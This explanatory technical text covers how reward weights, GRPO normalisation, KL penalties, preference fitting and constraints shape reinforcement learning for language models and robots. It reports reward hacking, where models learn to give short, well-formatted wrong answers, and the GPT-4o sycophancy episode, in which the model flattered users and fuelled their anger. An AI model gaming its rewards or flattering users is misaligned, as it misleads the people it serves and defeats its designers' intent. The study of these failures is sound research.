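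Whether a weight is safe can depend on the reward it multiplies. The larger Qwen3-4B, trained with a weight of 0.1 on a reward for negative answers, solved 61.6 per cent of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63.4 per cent when trained only on correctness. But with the same weight on a reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments), the model learned to make nine-token guesses and solved only 21.3 per cent.

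In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weights to accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one training run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

They compared fixed weights with methods that adjust the weights during training. These are the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks, out of 100:

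| Training weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 226 |
| Adjusted by recent progress (DRBO) | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 242 |
| Adjusted by three signals (AMRP) | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 200 |

The DRBO model beats the fixed-weight model on all three measures, so it would score higher under any positive weights. Training with equal weights therefore missed a policy that scores higher under those same weights. AMRP, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, produced the most accurate model, but it scores lowest under equal weights. It would beat the fixed-weight model only if accuracy were weighted more than about 2.1 times as heavily as each of the other measures. For a designer who cares mainly about accuracy, the equal weights are therefore wrong, and training also failed to find the best policy under them.

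Li, Woo and colleagues avoided the collapse by counting the second reward only when the answer was correct. A weighted sum can't do this, because any positive weight on short answers also rewards short wrong ones. With the new rule, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1 per cent of problems in four attempts, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter than those of the model trained only on correctness.

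## Weighting several rewards in language model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, each token it writes is an action, and each complete answer is usually an episode. As with robots, the reward is often a weighted sum. Typical terms score whether the answer is correct, follows a required format, stays within a length limit, is safe and pleases users. A simple program can check format and length, as well as correctness if the solution is known. Scores for safety and user approval often come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate an answer.

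For example, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models to write Python programs using seven terms:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Correct answer format | 0.05 |
| Valid syntax | 0.05 |
| Compiles | 0.05 |
| Runs without errors | 0.25 |
| Passes every test | 0.60 |
| Similar structure to a reference program (0 to 1) | 0.30 |
| Faster than the reference, if it passes every test (0 to 1) | 0.20 |

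A correctly formatted program that passes every test earns at least 1.00, because it must also have valid syntax, compile and run. A program that fails a test earns at most 0.70, so these weights rank working programs above failing ones. But many developers use a learning algorithm that rescales the sum before the model learns from it, which changes the weights' effect.

### How GRPO changes the weights

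Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it did better than the policy's average from the same point, and less likely if it did worse. The difference is the action's advantage. PPO estimates it with a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the collapse in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, instead compares several answers to the same question, often between 4 and 16. If r is an answer's weighted sum of rewards, every token in the answer gets the advantage

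A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Subtracting the mean is nearly harmless. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show that any quantity fixed before the model acts adds zero to the average update. (The group mean includes the answer itself, which only makes the updates slightly smaller.)

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because each question gets its own divisor. If a developer multiplies all the weights by 10, the divisor also grows tenfold and the advantages stay the same. A single weight also cancels if only its term varies within a group, because the weight multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula. For example, if every answer to a question is wrong and the answers differ only in length, a length weight of 0.001 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

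If correctness also varies, the length weight matters again. The following table shows how much higher the advantage of a short answer is than that of an equally correct long answer, when the weight on correctness is 1:

| Group of four answers | Length weight 0.1 | Length weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, one of them short | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| One right and short, one right and long, one wrong and short, one wrong and long | 0.20 | 0.89 |

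At a weight of 0.1, the question the model can't solve pushes it towards short answers about twelve times as strongly as the one it sometimes solves.

The effective weight on length therefore depends on how hard the questions are and how many answers the developer samples for each. If the model solves a question 20 per cent of the time, all the answers are wrong in 2.8 per cent of groups of 16 and 41 per cent of groups of four. If the model solves it 5 per cent of the time, all the answers are wrong in 44 per cent of groups of 16.

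### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO can also give the same advantage to answers of different quality. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate this with two yes-or-no rewards and two answers per question. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second answer earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. In both cases the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, although the second answer is better in the second case. (Some versions of the standard deviation give −1 and 1 instead.)

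Their method, GDPO, which they released in January 2026, changes the order of the calculation:

1. For each reward, subtract its group mean and divide by its own group standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the weights and add them up.
3. Normalise these sums across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

The totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71 after step 2, but the totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41. The weights also regain their effect. In the table above, raising the length weight from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the short answer's lead after step 2 from 0.23 to 1.15 in the first group and from 0.20 to 1.00 in the second. Step 3 preserves the ratios between these values because it divides everything by the same number.

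GDPO doesn't always distinguish answers with the same total reward. If two answers in a group of three earn only the first reward and the other earns only the second, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every answer. Liu and colleagues describe this group but say GDPO would give its answers non-zero advantages.

GDPO also removes differences in scale between rewards. A reward that ranges from −3 to 3 counts no more than one that ranges from 0 to 1 if both have the same weight, so weights tuned for GRPO may not suit GDPO.

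Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model has to call the right software functions in a set format. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps and averaged the results over five runs. GDPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 39.2 to 40.9 per cent.

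They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This also stops the weights from cancelling, but the smaller model then never learned the format. One possible reason is that the correctness reward had a range of 6 and the format reward a range of 1. Without the division, equal weights gave format much less influence.

In the mathematics experiments, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

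| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made answers much shorter but lost some accuracy on AIME, and GDPO lost less. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in ten. Liu and colleagues describe GDPO as consistently better, which fits the length results more closely than the accuracy results.

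With the smallest model, both methods earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps of training, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, and under GDPO it kept rising until training ended at step 500. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers grew sharply. Liu and colleagues attribute this second drop to GRPO's inaccurate advantages. For the two larger models, they report better control of length but no similar drop in correctness, so this evidence is weaker than the benchmark results.

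### A weight that seemed to do nothing

Liu and colleagues also varied the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the correctness weight at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, with either method. Only lowering it to 0.25 clearly made a difference. They conclude that a model tends to pursue an easy reward first, almost regardless of its weight.

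The reward itself offers a simpler explanation. On AIME, the untrained model was correct 55.4 per cent of the time and within the limit 14.4 per cent of the time. After GRPO it was correct 50.2 per cent of the time and within the limit 97.9 per cent of the time. At a length weight of w, the two models score

0.554 + 0.144w and 0.502 + 0.979w

so the model with short answers scores higher whenever w is above about 0.06. All four weights in the sweep were on the same side of this switch point. The switch point differs between questions, though. If a long answer raises the chance of being correct by 40 percentage points, for example, a length weight of 0.25 favours the long answer and a weight of 0.5 favours the short one. This could explain why behaviour began to change at 0.25.

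Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this rule and GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above its level before training, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Lowering the weight also had a steady effect. Restricting the reward to correct answers also prevented the collapse in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. It works partly because when every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero.

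### Later changes to the normalisation

Normalising each reward separately creates a new problem when the model has almost mastered one of them, because a rare formatting error, for example, can then outweigh a wrong answer. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the remaining answer gets a format advantage of −3.87, whereas a wrong answer gets a correctness advantage of only −1 when half the answers are correct.

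*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the weights for every batch. It weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. If 95 per cent of answers have the right format and 20 per cent are correct, the coefficients are 0.23 and 2, so correctness gets 8.7 times the weight of format. Developers can still multiply these weights by their own priorities.

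Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from GDPO and multiply each weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is how far the batch's average reward has risen from its minimum (0) to its maximum (1). The exponent γ here is a setting chosen by the developer, not a discount factor. With γ = 0.75 and the same figures for format and correctness, correctness gets 8 times the weight of format, which is close to SAW's result.

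A large enough exponent can reverse an answer's advantage. Suppose an answer has a format advantage of 2 and a correctness advantage of −0.5, with equal weights. Its total is zero when

2 × 0.05^γ = 0.5 × 0.8^γ

which gives γ = 0.5. Below that, training makes the answer more likely, and above it less likely.

CorrGRPO keeps the weighted sum and changes only the divisor. GRPO's divisor depends on the covariances between rewards, which are larger for rewards with large numerical ranges. Hu and colleagues replace the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on range. If only one reward varies, the divisor is 1 and the weight keeps its effect. But CorrGRPO doesn't distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2 in the two-answer example. The two rewards are perfectly correlated in the second case, so the divisor is 2 and the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5 in both cases.

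| Method | What it changes | Weight when only one reward varies | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | Normalises each reward separately | Keeps its effect | 1.7 to 2.6 points over GRPO in tool calling |
| SAW with GRPO | Raises the weights of rewards that still vary a lot | Still cancels | 0.1 to 1.0 points over GRPO in tool calling |
| Saturation-aware weights | Lowers the weights of rewards near their maximum | Keeps its effect | 3.8 points over GDPO in one set of mathematics tests |
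| CorrGRPO | Divides by a measure based on correlations | Keeps its effect | 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO in coding |

These gains come from different models and tests, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues provide the closest thing to a direct comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on correctness and length with several methods, using two or three seeds for each, and averaged accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

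| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| Saturation-aware weights (γ = 0.75) | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

GRPO lost almost 15 points of accuracy, and both methods with changing weights avoided most or all of that loss. Those two methods differed by about as much as results varied between seeds, which is weak evidence that one is better. Their answers were much longer than GDPO's. Lowering the weight on a reward that the model already earns almost in full allows its score on that reward to fall somewhat.

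Wang and colleagues note another limitation, which is that their rule assumes a reward far below its maximum can still improve. If a faulty grader marks a third of good answers as bad, that reward cannot get near its maximum, so it keeps a high weight however good the answers are.

### When length penalties make a model collapse

In the worst cases, answers become so short that the model can no longer solve the problems. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, a study from June 2026, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO and groups of 16 answers. In one version, the reward was 1 for a correct answer minus a penalty of up to 0.3 that grew with length, whether or not the answer was correct. Here are the results on 500 test problems:

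| | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| After 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| After 1,200 steps | 68.0% | 561 |

We can check whether the penalty was too large by scoring each model on the reward used in training. The penalty reaches its maximum at 8,192 tokens, so the scores are roughly 0.68 before training, 0.75 after 400 steps and 0.66 after 1,200 steps. By this estimate, the collapsed model at 1,200 steps scores lower than the model at 400 steps. The weighted reward was therefore higher for the better model, and the fault was in how GRPO learned from it.

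Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to groups in which every answer is wrong. In these groups the size of the length penalty cancels, so GRPO pushes the model towards shorter answers at full strength. Shorter reasoning probably also makes more answers wrong, which creates more such groups. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87, although Lee and colleagues say the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more similar. The problem is that a difference of a few tokens can have the same effect as a difference of thousands.

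Lee and colleagues' second experiment is harder to interpret. They gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short and varied a separate penalty on wrong answers. With penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, accuracy fell to between 62 and 66 per cent. They take this as evidence that even a tiny penalty causes collapse. However, one of two runs without the penalty also collapsed, to 59.6 per cent. The published formula also subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, but their explanation requires the opposite.

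They also argue that a simple length limit is safe, because small differences in length no longer affect the reward. Liu and colleagues' limit of 4,000 tokens fits this claim, but the model in *Multi-Reward Hacking* ended up making nine-token guesses under a limit of 200 tokens. A limit seems to be safe only if it leaves the model enough tokens to solve the problem.

The method that Lee and colleagues recommend has three parts:

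- Only correct answers can earn the bonus for being short.
- The target length follows the recent average length of correct answers.
- The weight on the bonus starts at 0.02 and rises by 2 per cent at a time while accuracy holds. If accuracy drops by 2 percentage points or more, the weight falls by 5 per cent.

With this method, the model reached 88.4 per cent accuracy and used 62 per cent fewer tokens than before training. On the hardest problems, its accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent.

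They also found that about 200 steps before accuracy fell, more than half of the groups in the collapsing runs had no variation in reward. The share stayed below 35 per cent in stable runs, so it is a useful warning sign.

### A sweep in which the weights hardly mattered

In *ProSR*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about the positions of objects in images. They rewarded correctness and format, and added two penalties. One applies if the model gives the same answer, with a similar pattern of uncertainty, when the image is replaced with a blank one. The other applies if the model becomes less certain towards the end of its reasoning.

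| Weight varied | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-image penalty | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| Late-uncertainty penalty | 68.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |

The figures are average accuracy in per cent over five benchmarks, with one penalty's weight held at 0.10 while the other's was varied. A fourfold change in either weight moved accuracy by less than 1 point, while removing both penalties lowered it to 64.0 per cent, so having the penalties mattered much more than their size.

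This makes sense if the rewards don't conflict, as with the simulated arm's distance and bonus terms, because the model can then avoid the penalties without giving up correct answers. GRPO may also have helped, because the size of a penalty cancels out whenever the penalty is the only term that varies.

One change did not show up in accuracy. The share of answers in which uncertainty rose late was 1.86 per cent at a penalty weight of 0.05 and 0.17 per cent at 0.10. This is a tenfold difference, but with 480 test questions it means roughly nine answers compared with one.

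### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

Reward weights have also affected a model that hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

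OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's reason: "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A new term can weaken an old one even if nobody changes the old weight. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the approval reward gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The candid answer scores higher until the weight on approval passes 0.5. Under GRPO, the new term also increases the divisor. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and vary equally, adding the second at the same weight cuts the primary reward's contribution to each advantage by 29 per cent. (These figures are illustrations. OpenAI's account does not describe its reward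 in this detail.)

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem before release. Some human testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI had asked them to focus on tone and style and had not mentioned sycophancy. People responded well to the update in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, and this persuaded OpenAI to launch it. Complaints followed once it was widely available.

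The favourable A/B tests were weak evidence that the new reward was safe. Like the reward, they measured whether users liked the answers in the short term, so they would tend to miss the same flaw. The testers' doubts were more informative because they came from a different kind of judgement.

The sycophancy in GPT‑4o may have come from putting too much weight on approval, or approval may be the wrong thing to measure. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, leaned towards the second view, writing that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. OpenAI's account can't settle the question, because the company made several changes in the same update and does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists planned fixes, including changes to the company's core training techniques and to the standing instructions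 the model receives.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers can limit the damage from a wrong weight by penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the new model's probability divided by the starting model's probability, then averages this over the new model's answers. Training maximises

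expected reward − β × KL divergence

where β is the KL coefficient. Li, Wan and colleagues, for example, set it to 0.04.

This resembles the temperature α in soft actor-critic, and we can find the best policy in the same way. The probability of each answer is proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward/β)

An entropy bonus gives the same formula without the starting probability, so it pulls the policy towards choosing at random, while a KL penalty pulls it towards the starting model. The two would be equivalent if the starting model chose every answer with equal probability.

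Suppose a model can give a candid or a flattering answer, the starting model flatters 10 per cent of the time, and the reward for flattery is higher by 0.1. The probability of flattery after training is then:

| Coefficient (α or β) | With a KL penalty | With an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.04 | 58% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 99.995% |

A large KL coefficient preserves the starting model's habits, good and bad, while with a small one, even a slight error in the weights can dominate what the model learns. Like a temperature, the coefficient also makes behaviour change more gradually as the weights pass a switch point.

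In the objective above, multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. This part of the analogy doesn't hold for GRPO, which normally applies the KL penalty separately, after normalising the rewards. Multiplying all the weights by 10 therefore leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged, and a developer who wants the model to stay closer to its starting point has to raise β. When only one reward varies within a group, normalisation cancels its weight, so that reward has its full effect relative to the KL penalty however small the weight is.

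## Fitting weights to preferences, searching for them, or using constraints instead

When trial and error keeps producing the wrong behaviour, a designer can stop choosing the weights by hand. Each alternative needs different information and has its own way of failing:

| Approach | What the designer supplies | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit weights to preferences | Choices between pairs of episodes | A person's time | Many different weights fit the same choices |
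| Treat stated weights as evidence | Weights, and the environment they were meant for | Heavy computation | The agent becomes too cautious |
| Search automatically | A description of the task and a way to compare agents | Many training runs | The comparison misses something important |
| Set limits | A maximum for each unwanted quantity | More quantities to estimate and control | The limit is impossible to meet, or training oscillates |
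| Set priorities | An order, with tolerances | Worse results on everything lower in the order | A small gain on one goal costs a lot on another |
| Add terms in stages | Which terms come first, and when to add the rest | Extra settings | A wrong reward stays wrong |
| Train one policy for all weights | A range of weights | A harder learning problem | It reaches only what a weighted sum can reach |

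Fitting weights to preferences won't help if no weights on the existing terms make the intended behaviour best. The test for a wrong weight in the section on specification gaming checks for this.

### Scoring weights against preferences

People often find it easier to choose the better of two episodes than to name a weight. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well a reward agrees with such choices. The designer calculates the return of both episodes in each pair and counts four kinds of pair:

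- P: the preferred episode has the higher return.
- Q: the other episode has the higher return.
- X: the returns are equal, but the person had a preference.
- Y: the person had no preference, but the returns differ.

The coefficient is then

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose an expert watches the four gaits from the earlier example and ranks them B, D, A, C, which gives six pairs. The coefficient depends on the jerk weight as follows:

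| Jerk weight | P | Q | X | Coefficient | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | A and B tie |
| 0.65 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | B |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | B |
| 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | C |

Every weight between about 0.67 and 1.25 scores 1, so the preferences give no reason to choose one of these weights over another. B is also the best policy at weights of 0.65 and 1.5, which score below 1, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that training will go wrong. If the expert preferred D to B, no weight would score above 0.67, because no weight puts D ahead of both A and B.

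In the Lunar Lander study described earlier, this coefficient was the score that Muslimani and colleagues showed to six of their 11 participants. Besides training more successful agents, those six reported a workload about 30 per cent lower than the others did. The individual results show how far the coefficient can be trusted:

| Final coefficient | Saw the coefficient | Adjustments | Landings on the pad |
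|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 79 | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 54 | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 16 | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 21 | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 5 | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 86 | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 8 | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 55 | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 19 | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 80 | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 89 | 99% |

The three rewards with the lowest scores all had a serious sign error. One rewarded crashing, and the other two rewarded moving away from the pad. The coefficient seems good at exposing gross mistakes. It is a much weaker guide above 0.6, since a reward scoring 0.62 led to success every time and one scoring 0.68 never did.

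One reason is that the coefficient measures only whether a reward ranks finished episodes correctly, not whether an agent can learn from it. The participant whose reward scored 0.73 had set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. This reward ranks landings above crashes, but an untrained agent rarely lands, so it gets little guidance.

### Learning the weights from preferences

An optimiser can also choose the weights. It can't use the coefficient directly, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the counts the same. Muslimani and colleagues therefore replaced each count with tanh of the difference in returns, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. They fitted the eight Lunar Lander weights to one expert's choices on 148 pairs and repeated this from ten random starting points. Here are some of the weights from three of the ten runs, along with the simulator's defaults:

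| Term | Run 1 | Run 3 | Run 7 | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the pad | −6.3 | −6.0 | −4.3 | −100 |
| Tilt | −18.0 | 0.1 | −3.3 | −100 |
| Crash | −32.9 | −15.4 | −9.8 | −100 |
| Safe landing | 99.3 | 22.8 | 8.8 | 100 |
| Alignment coefficient | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The weights from the ten runs differ in more than scale. The weight on landing was between 2 and 16 times the weight on distance, yet every coefficient was between 0.81 and 0.88. Each preference rules out only the weights that would reverse it, and 148 pairs still left many possible weights.

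Agents trained on the learned weights landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 50 per cent for weights learned with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for preferences, but the difference was small enough to be noise. The default weights had a lower coefficient than any learned set, yet agents trained on them succeeded every time, so a designer should still train and test an agent before accepting learned weights.

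Fixing most of the weights in advance leaves less to learn. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, researchers used 118 preferences to learn only the weights on overtaking and collisions. Preferences for aggressive driving gave an overtaking weight between 2.7 and 2.8 in all six runs. The resulting drivers averaged 24 collisions per race, compared with 1 for drivers trained on preferences for timid driving.

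In the timid runs, the cars did drive timidly even though the coefficient was always negative, meaning the learned rewards disagreed with the preferences more often than they agreed. The coefficient is therefore a limited guide to how the cars drive. The researchers picked the most timid or aggressive version of each driver from the later stages of training, which probably widened the gap between the two styles.

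### Treating stated weights as evidence

Designers usually choose weights with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated weights as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, and not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose weights that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

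probability of the stated weights ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour they produce)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose a designer states a jerk weight of 1, and the walking robot learns gait B. To keep the example small, suppose there were only three weights to choose from, one leading to each of A, B and C, and that β is 1. The chance that the designer would choose the weight leading to B depends on the true weight:

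| True jerk weight | Chance of choosing the weight that leads to B |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 12% |

So a stated weight of 1 suggests that the true weight is probably between 0.6 and 2.3, but it is weak evidence about where in that range it lies. A stated weight of 2 would have given the robot the same information, because it also leads to B.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's training map had dirt, grass and a target, but no lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the stated weights give no information about whether lava is harmless or disastrous. The robot then avoids lava because it takes the route with the best return under the worst plausible weights.

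This robot entered lava less often than one that took its reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to rely on 50 raw measurements per square. Both robots did worse when a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as "a giant pot of gold". The researchers suggest it could ask the designer about them instead. The method also must solve many planning problems to compare possible weights, and it works only if some weighted sum of the available measurements comes close to the true reward.

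A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer tune separate weights for each training environment, then infers a common reward that would explain them all. For example, if tuning suggests a jerk weight between 0.6 and 2.3 in one environment and between 1.5 and 4 in another, together they suggest a value between 1.5 and 2.3.

### Letting a language model search

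Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, automated both the terms and the weights. They gave GPT-4o, a language model that stronger ones have since overtaken, a list of the game's variables and the goal of winning races with good sportsmanship. Each round of the search had five steps:

1. The model writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simple terms.
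2. The alignment coefficient selects the five that best match preferences from earlier rounds.
3. A variant of SAC trains an agent on each.
4. A second model compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, to pick the best one.
5. A person comments on that agent, and the comments go into the next round.

After four rounds, the researchers trained a new agent on the final reward. They ran the whole search ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, a champion-level driver trained on a reward that experts designed. Every agent started last against 19 of the game's own drivers. An agent failed the driving standard if it spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

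| Version | Met the driving standard | Beat GT Sophy's average place | Best agent's distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | | | 318 m |
| Human expert | | | 549 m |

Human comments made the most difference to driving quality. The second model agreed with people's choices 74 per cent of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (79 per cent). But without a person involved, most searches still ended in too many collisions or too much time off the track.

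Each search trained 20 agents for a fifth of the usual time, which adds up to four full training runs before the final agent. A full run takes about ten days on one graphics card and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Step 2 probably saved little, because the coefficient did not predict which rewards would do well until about 100 preferences had been collected, and each search collected at most 40.

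Ma and colleagues found that changing only the weights could make almost all the generated rewards closely match their best one. They tested this on two searches that had ended badly. For each, they adjusted the weights until the reward matched the best one on recorded driving, corrected the overall scale, and retrained the agent. The first agent improved, while the second finished in better places but had more collisions.

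Two cases can't show how often reweighting is enough, but the second shows that two rewards can agree almost perfectly on recorded driving and still train agents that drive differently. Collisions may take up too few steps to affect the match much, and a new agent can reach situations that the recordings don't contain. The correction for scale matters because Ma and colleagues fixed SAC's temperature at 0.01. Some of the original rewards may have done badly because of their scale rather than their ratios.

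### Replacing a weight with a limit

A designer who knows how much jerk is acceptable can set a limit instead of a penalty. Let J be a policy's average progress, K its average jerk and d the limit. The problem is then to

maximise J subject to K ≤ d

The usual method gives the limit a multiplier, λ (lambda), and looks for the policy that maximises

J − λ(K − d)

For any fixed λ, the part λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one for an ordinary reward with a jerk weight of λ. Instead of choosing this weight, the designer lets training adjust it:

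λ ← max(0, λ + η × (K − d))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it is below it. Automatic temperature in SAC applies the same rule to a minimum level of entropy.

Suppose the walking robot has a jerk limit of 5, and η is 0.01. When the multiplier λ is below 0.6, the robot learns gait A, whose jerk of 8 raises λ by 0.03 per update. When λ is above 0.6, it learns gait B, whose jerk of 3 lowers λ by 0.02 per update. λ therefore keeps crossing 0.6, and the robot uses gait A for about 40 per cent of the updates and gait B for about 60 per cent. Averaged over training, its jerk is 5 and its progress is 8.2.

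That mixture is the best way to meet the limit on average, but no fixed weight makes it score higher than both of the policies it combines. If the designer stops training at the wrong moment, they get A alone, which breaks the limit. To use the mixture, they have to save both policies and alternate between them.

If the robot must use a single gait, D is the best one within the limit, but no weight selects it, so the multiplier can't find it. A method that scores policies in a non-linear way can. One example is a logarithmic barrier, which gives each policy a score of

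J + log(d − K)/t

where t sets how sharply the penalty rises near the limit. With a limit of 5.5 and t = 10, B scores 7.09 and D scores 7.93, while A is over the limit and has no valid score. With t = 1, B wins by 7.92 to 7.31, because the penalty for being near the limit is too strong.

The barrier also acts like a weight on jerk that changes during training. For small increases in jerk, that weight is 1/(t(d − K)), which is 0.04 for B and 0.2 for D when t is 10.

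The quantity the designer limits matters as much as the method. If a jerk above 6 breaks the gearbox, a limit on average jerk isn't enough, because it still allows the mixture. Limiting the share of episodes with a jerk above 6 to 1 per cent almost rules out A and, with no other penalty on jerk, makes D the main choice. A penalty of more than 2 for each such episode would also put D first. Measuring how often these episodes occur makes D reachable, and using a limit means the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for them.

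### Limits on seven walking robots

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used constraints alongside rewards to train walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. They wrote that earlier controllers often needed ten or more reward terms and several months of tuning. Their reward has three terms, which penalise errors in following commands, high joint torques and abrupt actions.

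More than ten constraints cover everything else. Some limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its safe range or the body touching the ground. Others limit an average, such as the speed at which the feet slip.

Kim and colleagues retuned only the torque weight for each new robot. They started from the value for a reference robot and scaled it in inverse proportion to mass, so a robot twice as heavy began with half the torque weight. They report natural gaits and performance comparable to the best controllers of the time, in simulation and on real robots.

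The designer still has more than a dozen numbers to set, but most are easier to choose than weights. A limit on joint speed comes from the motor's specification, and the training code can often read it from the robot's description file. A minimum foot height of 10 centimetres means the same thing on any robot, whereas the effect of a weight depends on all the other terms in the reward.

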